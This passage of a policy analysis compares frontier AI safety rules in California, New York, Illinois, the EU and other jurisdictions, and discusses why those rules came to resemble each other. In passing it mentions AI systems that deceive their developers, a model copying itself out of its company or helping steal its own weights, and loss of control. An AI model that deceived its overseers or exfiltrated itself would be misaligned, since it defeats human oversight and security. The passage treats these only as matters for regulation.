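The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS notes that the Act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to the Code of Practice. A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show the European Commission that it complies with the Act in another adequate way.

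METR's summary of the Code, updated in July 2026, describes a framework much like those in the state laws. But the Code also requires a developer to send the AI Office a report before a model goes on the EU market, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The state laws call for summaries of risk assessments but do not require the developer to justify its decision to an authority.

The Code also requires developers to protect their models against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. It counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider. Under the U.S. state laws, a developer describes its own security practices and must then follow them as described.

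Independent evaluators should examine each new model, and the most capable models again at least every six months. The Code recommends giving them at least twenty working days to test a model before release. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to an existing one, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. Both this requirement and the one in Illinois can be called "third-party assessment", but these evaluators test the model, whereas an Illinois auditor checks the company's compliance.

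### The provisions compared

Published comparisons of these laws contradict each other on some basic facts. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for incident reports, but the statute sets it at 72 hours. CSIS also reports that SB 53 applies from January 2027, a year after it took effect, perhaps because state agencies' first annual reports are due then. The table's state entries follow the statutes wherever possible, and most of its EU entries follow METR's summary.

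| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market |
| Compute threshold | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the AI Office can add or exempt models |
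| Revenue threshold for large developers | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year | None |
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks or serious crimes, and loss of control, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage | As in California | As in California | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
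| Framework | Write it, follow it and review it yearly | The same, in more detail | As in California | Write it, follow it, and state how the company decides that a risk is acceptable |
| Publication | The framework and a report on each new model | As in California | The same, plus the audit findings | Full documents go to the AI Office; the public gets summaries only where these help to assess or reduce risk |
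| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | As in New York | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Optional, but developers must disclose them | As in California | Yearly audit of compliance | Evaluation of each new model, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes | A promise in the Code, backed by a separate EU directive |
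| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Similar to the other states, according to METR | 3% of global annual turnover |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The maximum penalties differ widely. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. That is 1,500 times the $1 million California can seek for a single violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents in California and New York, but the penalty clauses there mention only large developers.

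The regimes also differ in what regulators and the public can see. The state laws require developers to publish their frameworks, which rivals and researchers can then read, but give officials no power to reject them. The EU's AI Office sees more than state authorities do, but the public may see less than it does under the state laws.

### Agreement on how to govern, disagreement on what

CSIS compared nine frameworks up to June 2026. Six were state bills: S.B. 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, and two bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that had not passed. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic's proposal for legislation. CSIS found four measures in all nine: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment, and risk mitigation. Most also covered security, incident reporting, and whistleblowers.

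The frameworks differ in what these measures apply to. S.B. 1047 covered compute providers and auditors, while SB 53 and RAISE apply only to developers. EU rules cover smaller models than the state laws do. They also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and the EU's Code counts harm to a single person as a serious incident. If someone used a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to manipulate voters, the developer could have duties under the Code but none under the state laws. CSIS describes the frameworks as converging on how to govern a model but diverging on what to govern.

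The agreement is real, but the count of nine overstates it. Six of the nine are American state bills, some of which took their text from one another, and two are company commitments or proposals, which were never laws. Among the four regimes in the table, only three of the six possible pairs share a compute threshold, and all three are pairs of states. As in the earlier example of nine states and the EU, the agreement is among the states. The fourth shared measure, publication, is also weaker in Europe, where the Code calls only for summaries, and only where they are useful.

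CSIS presents the shared measures as a minimum that the parties could agree on, not as sufficient, and observes that the bills lost their most controversial provisions as they came to resemble one another. No state bill since S.B. 1047 has contained the shutdown duty, and RAISE lost its deployment bar. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to limit access to its Mythos model, as the company did in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. The AI Office has since gained the power to request a recall, but none of the three state laws lets officials keep a dangerous model off the market.

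Illinois is an exception to this pattern. It adopted the common text and added an audit requirement that its predecessors had rejected. A shared template therefore need not stop a state from experimenting with stricter rules, though Illinois is only one example.

### A theft in which nobody is hurt

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large frontier developer discovers that criminals have copied the weights of its most capable model. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign yet that the criminals have used the model. The developer has signed the Code and offers the model in all three states and in the EU.

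The developer cannot take the weights back, but an early report would give a government time to warn likely targets and other developers.

Under the Code, the developer must report the theft to the AI Office by 6 March. METR's summary gives a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights. The developer must send further reports at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the root cause.

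In California, a developer would not have to report a theft of model weights that injured no one, because SB 53 covers such a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The law's separate category for models that deceive their developer might apply if the model had helped to steal its own weights, but not to an ordinary burglary.

The 24-hour rule does not fill the gap, because it applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk. Read literally, the law would not require a report until somebody was hurt, even if the thieves were known to be planning an attack. A regulator might interpret the law more broadly, and the developer could still report the information voluntarily.

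New York and Illinois define the theft the same way, including the words about death or bodily injury. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but in this case the 72 hours never begin. New York's office might be able to close this gap because it may consider additional reporting requirements. Neither California nor Illinois gives its reporting agency such a broad power in its incident provisions.

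New York's original bill would have treated the theft differently. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* quotes a definition that included the theft of model weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a frontier model by criminals would very likely have qualified even if nobody had been injured, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report it. In negotiations with Hochul, legislators kept the 72-hour deadline but accepted California's definition, which mattered far more in this case.

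SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. In its whistleblower chapter, the theft of weights also counts if it leads to damage to or loss of property. But that chapter determines which employees the law protects, not what companies must report. An employee who reasonably believed that such a theft had created a serious danger of catastrophe could tell the attorney general under the law's protection, even though the employer would not have to report it.

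In California, the developer still faces a penalty for breaking its own framework if the theft happened because it had not followed security practices the framework promised. If the framework also promised to tell the government about any theft, the developer must do that too. A developer that promised more could therefore have more duties than another that suffered the same theft.

Now suppose that on 20 April the criminals use the model in an attack that injures someone, and the developer learns of it the same day. Unless further danger is imminent, reports are due in New York and Illinois by 23 April and in California by 5 May. The AI Office would have learned of the theft 48 days before New York and Illinois, and up to 60 days before California.

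Only the EU's rules require a report of the theft itself, even though New York and Illinois, with their 72-hour deadlines, look stricter than the EU with its five days. Comparing only the deadlines would therefore rank these laws wrongly. The laws differ in what counts as an incident, and the three levels that Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer used for pollution rules don't reveal this either. On those levels, all four regimes share the policy and the instrument, and their deadlines are at least of the same order. Researchers who want to know whether two provisions are alike should therefore apply both to the same event and compare who has to do what.

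The shared definition makes the three states easier to compare, because their yearly totals of incidents reviewed by state officials will count mostly the same things. California will publish its totals from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. The AI Office's figures will also include thefts in which nobody was hurt, so they will not match the states' totals.

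## Why the American and European rules came to resemble each other

New York and Illinois treat the theft of a model as an incident only once somebody has been hurt, because they took California's definition before anyone knew whether it worked. This counts against the third premise, that policy mixes grow alike because governments learn from one another's results. The American and European rules could also have grown alike because companies applied EU rules everywhere, states copied a neighbour's text, the same people worked on several texts, legislators wrote into law what developers already did, or bargaining removed whatever was controversial. These explanations lead to different predictions about the order of events, the wording of the laws and the people involved.

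### The order of events

A government can learn from another's results only if the other's rule has been in force for a while before it decides.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework |
| October 2023 | President Biden issues Executive Order 14110; the G7 countries publish a code of conduct for AI developers |
| May 2024 | Companies sign the Seoul commitments |
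| June 2024 | The EU enacts the AI Act |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes S.B. 1047 |
| July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice appears in its final form |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs RAISE on condition that legislators amend it |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act |
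| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU can enforce its duties |

Hochul agreed to California's text 13 days before the California law, SB 53, took effect. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported then that SB 53 would become effective "next month". She signed the amended version on 27 March (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), when SB 53 had been in effect for twelve weeks and California had not yet published any incident totals. Europe had no results either. In February 2026, Christoph still expected companies to prepare their first model reports under the Code that spring (*The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, 2026).

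Legislators learned from the veto of S.B. 1047 what a governor would sign, but one change in New York might reflect more than that. An early version of RAISE covered distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, probably because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong one in January 2025. CSIS thinks New York's legislators dropped the reference because they understood that other techniques could produce small, powerful models that the clause would miss. If so, they learned from an argument rather than a result, and the deletion still left those other models uncovered. But the reference would also have disappeared if they had simply replaced their text with California's.

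### The Brussels effect

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the EU exports its rules through markets, without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out the conditions for this. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to regulate it and a willingness to enforce strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than something mobile, such as capital. Companies must also gain more from following one standard everywhere than from keeping a laxer one for other markets. This usually happens when their product or conduct is "non-divisible", meaning that it is illegal, impractical or too expensive to vary by market.

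Bradford uses the term "de facto Brussels effect" for cases where companies follow the EU rule worldwide while other governments keep their own laws. The effect becomes de jure when those governments adopt the rule too. In her account, companies drive this second step, because exporters that have already paid to meet the European standard lobby for it at home so that competitors who sell only domestically have to pay as well.

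Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, doubts that AI meets the last condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises his April 2026 essay, *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*. To comply with the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing data, and afterwards had no economic reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the accompanying risk assessments and disclosures. Keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with building the model. Christoph makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, because EU rules might eventually require changes to the models themselves. But he thinks the EU could shape practice this way only if it specified the requirements early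 enough.

The same study contrasts this with M. V. Iradukunda's October 2025 article for the ILINA Program. *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* argues that the Code's safety measures all apply to the model, not to the products built on it. Since customising a model for each market is expensive, the Code would become the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

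Each of them seems to be right about some of the Code's duties. A developer cannot protect its model weights in Europe alone, because a thief will take the easiest copy to reach. If an outside evaluator finds a dangerous capability, the developer also knows about it when offering the model in the United States. But a company can write a report only for the AI Office, set its filters by the user's country, and release a model in the United States while European testing continues. Security and testing are therefore the parts of the Code most likely to spread through the market.

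Even a strong de facto effect would change what companies do but not American law. The leading American developers have little reason to push for the de jure step, in which European-style rules become law at home, because nearly all of them sell in Europe and they have few purely domestic rivals for such a law to burden. In New York, technology companies pressed for a weaker law rather than a European-style one.

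The wording of SB 53 does not look European either. In their 2026 comparison, Gomez and colleagues found that the law's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the AI Act. The Code appeared more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53, so it could have had some influence. But if California's drafters borrowed from it, they took ideas and put them in their own words.

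Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) forecast that parts of the proposed AI Act would have both de facto and de jure Brussels Effects, with the de facto effect especially likely among large US companies whose systems the Act calls "high-risk". They wrote before ChatGPT was released and before the EU added most of its rules for general-purpose models, so their forecast was largely about other provisions. The de jure forecast has not held up well so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds few imitators of the Act apart from Peru.

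### The Sacramento effect

Bradford built her idea on the California effect, in which companies that must meet California's strict standards apply them to everything they make. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's amendment "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", named after California's capital. Under the California effect, car makers spread the state's emission standards by selling cleaner cars, whereas New York's governor adopted California's text. She also used it to replace a stricter bill, while the California effect normally makes rules stricter.

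The evidence from New York is consistent with states copying one another, since its text matches California's and the officials responsible gave uniformity as their reason. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal "nearly verbatim" to California's SB 53. She could insist on it because New York governors often agree to sign a bill only if legislators promise to amend it afterwards. Hochul said the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment because it reduced "patchwork policy", a reason that, like Hochul's, doesn't depend on whether California's law prevents harm.

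CSIS confirms that key state legislators coordinated. They probably did so more closely after California passed SB 53. New York's legislature had already passed its own, stricter bill, RAISE, and gave up much of it only under pressure from the governor. That history fits poorly with the GW Regulatory Studies Center's view that the three state laws appear to be a deliberate set, in which California supplied transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit.

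Copying is a good explanation for the long identical passages in the three state laws, but it cannot explain why those laws resemble the EU's rules, because the state laws and the EU's rules share an outline but hardly any text.

### The same people in Sacramento and Brussels

CSIS proposes that the American and European texts resemble each other because they developed together between late 2023 and 2025, with many of the same participants, and not because of the Brussels effect. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, publicly supported S.B. 1047. Shortly after Newsom vetoed the bill, Bengio began to chair the group that wrote the Code's measures for reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California report that Newsom had requested and was a vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency. Many of the same civil society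 organisations, some funded by the same philanthropies, contributed on both sides of the Atlantic, as did the same few companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The circle includes some of the people who assess the rules. Bommasani also helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. CSIS thanks Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who co-wrote the piece on the Sacramento effect, for reviewing its study, so even these rival accounts of the convergence are not entirely independent.

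The texts also share sources. Executive Order 14110 set a compute threshold for frontier models, and most state bills still use it, although the Trump administration has moved sharply away from the rest of the order. EU negotiators, who were drafting their own chapter on frontier AI at about the same time, used the American threshold as a benchmark and then chose a lower one. Both sides also drew on the G7's code of conduct. Members of the European Parliament said that it had directly inspired some sections of the AI Act, according to CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, and American officials said that the G7's work had helped with theirs. The code's eleven principles were too vague for a developer to implement, so it could have supplied topics but not detailed duties.

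This explanation fits the transatlantic evidence better than the Brussels effect does. A shared circle of advisers working for different legislatures at the same time would probably produce texts with the same headings but different wording. The weakness is that CSIS shows who was present, not who wrote what. The advisers also did not always prevail in California. Bengio backed the bill that failed, and Bommasani's report recommended outside evaluation of models, which the Code requires, with exceptions, but SB 53 leaves optional. CSIS is itself trying to persuade Washington, where a law that looks European is harder to pass, and it tells the US government not to regard the convergence as the import of EU-style rules.

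Some of the resemblance may come from law that is older than AI policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the Great American AI Act and the EU's AI Act both follow the pattern of product safety law, which defines the product and who is responsible for it, requires checks against safety requirements before sale and makes companies report what goes wrong. Two legislatures drawing on the same legal tradition could arrive at similar outlines separately. However, the centre concedes that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not fit this pattern, and those are the rules that resemble the American ones. The argument is stronger for single provisions such as New York's 72-hour deadline, which has precedents in rules on data breaches and cyberattacks.

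### Company practice as a first draft

Legislators may also have legally required what the leading developers were already doing. If so, the laws should follow the practice, use its concepts and add little to it. Safety frameworks fit this pattern closely. Anthropic published one two years before California required them, and the state laws still let developers decide most of the contents.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or were doing. CSIS reports that the paper found a great deal of alignment. The European Commission presented this alignment as an advantage. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in a statement that AI stakeholders had co-designed the Code and that it was "aligned with their needs"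 (quoted in IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

Companies and governments influenced each other. Many developers wrote frameworks because governments had asked for them at the Seoul summit. Later, while the states were debating their bills, Anthropic published a proposal, addressed to legislators, for a transparency law. A legislator who took up that proposal would have been following the company's advice as well as its practice.

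Codification explains the safety framework and the other measures that CSIS found everywhere. It is a weaker explanation for incident reporting to a government, which most of the laws require, since the companies' Seoul commitments do not clearly include it. It explains the Illinois audit least, since seven of the twelve developers in the earlier scoring of frameworks got no marks even for involving internal auditors.

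### What bargaining removed

CSIS calls the shared measures the "minimum common denominator" that the parties could accept. If bargaining produced these measures, the duties that companies opposed most should have disappeared from successive bills, whatever their merits. Shutdown powers, New York's ban on releasing unsafe models, and the audits in California and New York were all dropped. New York's penalties were also negotiated. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says that Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, but the final text kept a higher fine for repeat violations.

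After SB 53 passed, negotiators on every later bill could settle on its terms. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", because RAISE and the Massachusetts bill moved quickly towards California's version. Alex Bores, one of RAISE's sponsors, said some in the industry had argued that no state should go further than SB 53, and that New York's additions proved them wrong. Illinois has since become a better example of a state going further.

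The dispute over outside evaluation ended differently in different places, although many of the same companies took part. In Europe, companies complained that a requirement for outside evaluators went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The requirement survived with exceptions. Perhaps the companies had less leverage in Europe than in California and New York, where they could still hope for a veto. The AI Act was already law, and rejecting the Code would not free them from it.

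Bargaining explains what was left out of the laws better than what was included, because someone had to propose the safety framework before anyone could agree that it was the least objectionable duty. The most plausible history combines several of the explanations, and it does not depend on anyone having known whether the rules worked. Companies and a small circle of experts supplied the common ideas on both sides of the Atlantic, negotiations removed many of the stricter ones, and two other states then copied what remained in California's law.

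### Why a shared source weakens the evidence

When several legislatures choose the same rule, it is tempting to conclude that the rule must be good. How far this is justified depends on whether they chose it separately. Suppose that three groups of drafters each choose between two versions of a rule, and that each group has a 70% chance of picking the better one. If they work independently, all three pick the better version with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and the worse one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

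0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 93%

If the second and third groups copied the first, their agreement adds no evidence and the chance is still 70%. An observer who initially thought copying and independent work equally likely should put the chance at about 76% after seeing all three agree. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the suspicion of a common source reduces the value of agreement as evidence.

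States that draw on a common source also repeat its mistakes. All three states' laws have the same gap over stolen models, and all three define a large developer by its revenue. City & State New York explains that New York's original test, based on spending on computing power, would have covered start-ups that have raised billions from investors but earn almost nothing. The test would also have covered Chinese developers, whose revenues are generally lower. Such companies now escape the main duties in all three states. If California alone had made these choices, New York's experience might have exposed the problems with them.

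Researchers saw this danger in the AI Act before the American laws existed. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, warned that countries using the Act as a template would import its shortcomings. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly concluded from their forecast that the design of the EU's rules would matter to the whole world if those rules spread.

The EU's rules avoid some of the mistakes in California's. The Code requires developers to report a theft of weights whether or not anyone is hurt, and the AI Office can add a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. Agreement between the EU and California is therefore better evidence that a rule is sound than agreement between California and New York, though it is still weak evidence. Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found gaps in incident reporting, including no duty to report near misses and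 no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. A group of experts can also overlook problems that none of them has experienced, and CSIS notes that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent.

### Shared expertise as a form of learning

A defender of the optimistic argument can reply that governments in a new field can learn before any law has results, by drawing on people who have tested models, studied companies' frameworks or seen how regulators handle aircraft and medicines. An expert who moves from the California report to the EU's Code brings that knowledge, including objections to earlier drafts. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that the AI Act's influence abroad looks less like the Brussels effect than like experimentalist governance, in which authorities pursue broad common goals in their own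 ways, compare results and revise the rules.

The reply is partly right. Drafters who share good evidence should agree more often than drafters who share none, and the legislators did not choose their provisions at random. But experts can only pass on what is known, and nobody yet knew how a disclosure law affects the safety of frontier models. Experimentalist governance also depends on its last step, revising rules based on their results, which had not happened when the states and the EU settled their texts.

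The network of people who worked on both sets of rules could make that step easier, because they can recognise when a Californian incident report bears on a European duty and they know whom to call. California's technology officials have to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, and the EU plans to review the Code every two years. Those reviews will be the first chances to change the rules in response to what happened under them. They would be more convincing if they included some outsiders, since the people who designed a provision have the most to lose if it turns out to be useless.

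## Convergence in China and the rest of the world

The California and EU drafters shared advisers and sources, so their agreement is weak evidence about what governments elsewhere would choose. Most other countries have no frontier developer. China has several, but its political system differs greatly from the American and European ones. If AI rules tend to converge in general, they should converge in these places too.

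### What governments want from AI

National AI strategies are the easiest documents to compare, because so many governments have written one. Faveri and Bhasin read their 74 strategies twice, first to list the goals, approaches and principles, then to record which ones each strategy contained. They found the most agreement on economic aims. Support for national AI research appears in 71 strategies, building national capacity in 61, and becoming a leader in AI in 59. Ethical use is almost as common as research, but human rights goals are much rarer, and fewer than 30 strategies encourage public consultation.

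The agreement on research is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because a government is unlikely to publish an AI strategy that opposes research. The governments that want to lead in AI cannot all do so. Their shared ambition makes them rivals, which could make cooperation harder.

Faveri and Bhasin also argue that the strategies have converged faster since 2020, but their evidence for this is weak. They counted how many strategies contained each element in each year, but the number of strategies published varied from three in 2017 to 18 in 2019 and five in 2025. They acknowledge this problem, but thought each year had too few strategies for percentages to solve it. They also left out 11 strategies that were not in English, and did not test what caused the similarities.

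Faveri and Bhasin find that national strategies in Africa follow the African Union's strategy more closely than EU members' strategies follow the European Commission's, although the African Union's strategy is not binding. They suggest that governments with few AI policy staff use the regional document as a blueprint. If so, a shortage of expertise leads to convergence by copying, because these governments are the least able to study how a policy worked elsewhere.

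### What twenty jurisdictions require

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examines specific provisions rather than general aims. It covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and looks for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. It lists 382 provisions in 101 documents as of the end of July 2026. Eleven jurisdictions cover all four subjects, counting EU law for France and Germany, and only South Africa covers none.

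Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. The study counts ten jurisdictions with no binding provision of their own but names only nine: France, Germany, Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa.

Many jurisdictions address AI evaluation, but few require it by law. Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on evaluating AI. Six of these are binding, four of the six require someone to carry out an evaluation, and two of the four apply to the company that built the model. Those two are in the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. The study's abstract omits the Korean provision and states that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. That is close to the truth in practice, because Article 30 asks companies to make an effort to have "high-impact" AI certified before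 they offer it, which is much weaker than the EU's requirement to test a model.

Even provisions on the same danger, such as loss of control, differ. The United Arab Emirates' ethics guidelines ban AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's Code tells developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. A developer could satisfy any one of these without satisfying the others.

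The study has two important limits. It based its four subjects partly on the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. It also recorded the rules at only one date, so it cannot show change over time.

### Governing models built elsewhere

A country without a frontier developer can regulate the banks, hospitals, online platforms and government offices that use a model, but it cannot inspect the model during training or license the company that trains it. Most of the rules in the twenty-jurisdiction mapping apply to these users, usually through institutions that already had power over them. Nearly four in five of the 144 public bodies in the mapping existed before they began working on AI.

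This lets a regulator act without waiting for a legislature. A central bank can tell its licensed banks to have outside experts review their AI suppliers, as the Central Bank of the UAE does, and a bank that ignores the guidance risks its licence. But the rule covers only what the older regime covers. If a chatbot helps someone plan an attack, and there is no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment, there may be no duty to report it.

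Eleven jurisdictions have set up their own bodies to test frontier models, but only the EU's can act on its findings. The others depend on developers to cooperate, which gives small markets little protection if a test finds a problem.

Some governments appear to be waiting for the EU. An expert who reviewed the Swiss findings attributed Switzerland's lack of rules to its reliance on the AI Act, which already applies to many companies that operate there. This is close to free-riding, although Switzerland has not copied anything. Switzerland benefits if a developer improves a model to comply with the Act, but not if the developer only has to send a report to the AI Office.

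By contrast, Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with binding duties for model providers. None had passed by the end of July 2026. Two Chilean experts did not expect their country's bill to advance in its current form. One of them said that the government's text was closely modelled on the EU AI Act and that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings.

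### South Korea and Japan

South Korea is the only country in the sample that has written binding rules for model developers on its own initiative. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A company must assess and manage a model's risks throughout the model's life if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the technology is state of the art, and the possible harm is severe.

South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the same as California's, but the duty is closer to the EU's because the law requires companies to manage risk, not just to follow their published plans. The EU treats a model above 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk unless the company can show otherwise, while a model above South Korea's threshold must still meet the law's other two conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has extra duties in the EU but none of these duties in South Korea.

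The AI Basic Act also has no channel for reporting serious incidents. Guidelines for the financial sector recommend that companies report them to their supervisor, but the guidelines are voluntary and do not apply to developers. A notification for the largest models, on which the government was consulting in mid-2026, might fill part of the gap.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 set up a government headquarters led by the prime minister, provided for a national plan, and called for companies to cooperate with government policy. It imposes no fines. The mapping records 25 Japanese provisions, none of them binding.

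Japanese companies may still have less freedom than the texts suggest. A 2026 guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to the government to complete check sheets, with tests before release and after major updates. It binds only companies that want government contracts, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". This is one person's account, though the researchers heard of similar behaviour in Chile and the United Arab Emirates. If it is right, Japan and South Korea differ more in their laws than in how companies there behave.

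### One word, three meanings

The United States, the EU and China all say they want AI to be safe. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested whether they mean the same thing by "safe". They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of 15 words through each collection and measured which words shared a window with "safety" more often than expected by chance. A score of 0 means that a word appears with "safety" no more often than chance, and 1 means that the two words always appear together.

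The word closest to "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (with a score of 0.52), "robustness" in the American texts (0.38), and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product that must not injure people or their rights, the United States treats it as an engineered system that must work reliably, and China treats it as a service that must not disturb social order. They argue that the three are governing different things under the same name, and that technical adjustments cannot align their rules.

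The American result may rest on a single use of "robustness", because a word that appears once falls inside 15 successive windows, and "robustness" falls inside only 15 in the whole American collection. The EU link to "health" is much firmer, since the word falls inside 975 windows, but the AI Act repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights" many times. Translation also matters, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so in any country it would be closer to "stability" than the English word "safety" is.

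Guo and Zhang are right that governments that use the same word have not necessarily accepted the same duty. But their conclusion about cooperation is too strong, because governments with different ideas of safety can agree on a narrow matter, such as how to secure model weights.

Local policies in the two countries are more alike than their national policies. Lin Zhu and colleagues compared 200 American and Chinese policy documents from 2016 to July 2024, according to a summary by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026). California's policies resembled Guangdong's, and Montana's resembled those of Qinghai, a poorer Chinese province. Wealth and technical capacity shaped local policies more than the political system did. Officials seem to have solved similar problems independently, since those in Montana and Qinghai had little reason to consult each other. However, the similarities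 were mostly in attracting talent, working with universities and improving public services, not in limits on dangerous models.

### China's policy mix

China has no comprehensive AI law. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, said in its legislative agenda that it would speed up work on one, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). For now, separate regulations cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and technical standards supply much of the detail.

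China's main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The service must uphold "core socialist values". The technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates those values and including discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of personal rights.

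These measures, like the EU's rules, give an authority information about the service and the power to intervene. No American state has a comparable procedure. But China's duties depend on whether the public can use a service, not on how much computation went into the model. The measures exempt companies that use a model only internally. California's SB 53, by contrast, covers catastrophic risks from internal use, which could include an accident with an unreleased model.

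Chinese guidance is much closer to Western frontier rules than Chinese regulation is. In September 2026, National Technical Committee 260, a national standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to show recursive self-improvement and that its development might outpace human foresight and control. The document also sets out a method for grading risks, a separate framework for AI agents, and a plan for regulatory sandboxes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that loss of control and the misuse of open-source models were already concerns in version 2.0.

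In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, an official discussing the framework described a combination of self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators. Another official in the report admitted that routine professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards were still lacking.

It is doubtful that the framework mandates controls, although *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes it that way. The framework comes from a standards committee, and Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* called the first version non-binding guidance. However, AI safety has gained political weight, entering China's Five-Year Plan for the first time in the plan for 2026–2030 (*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026).

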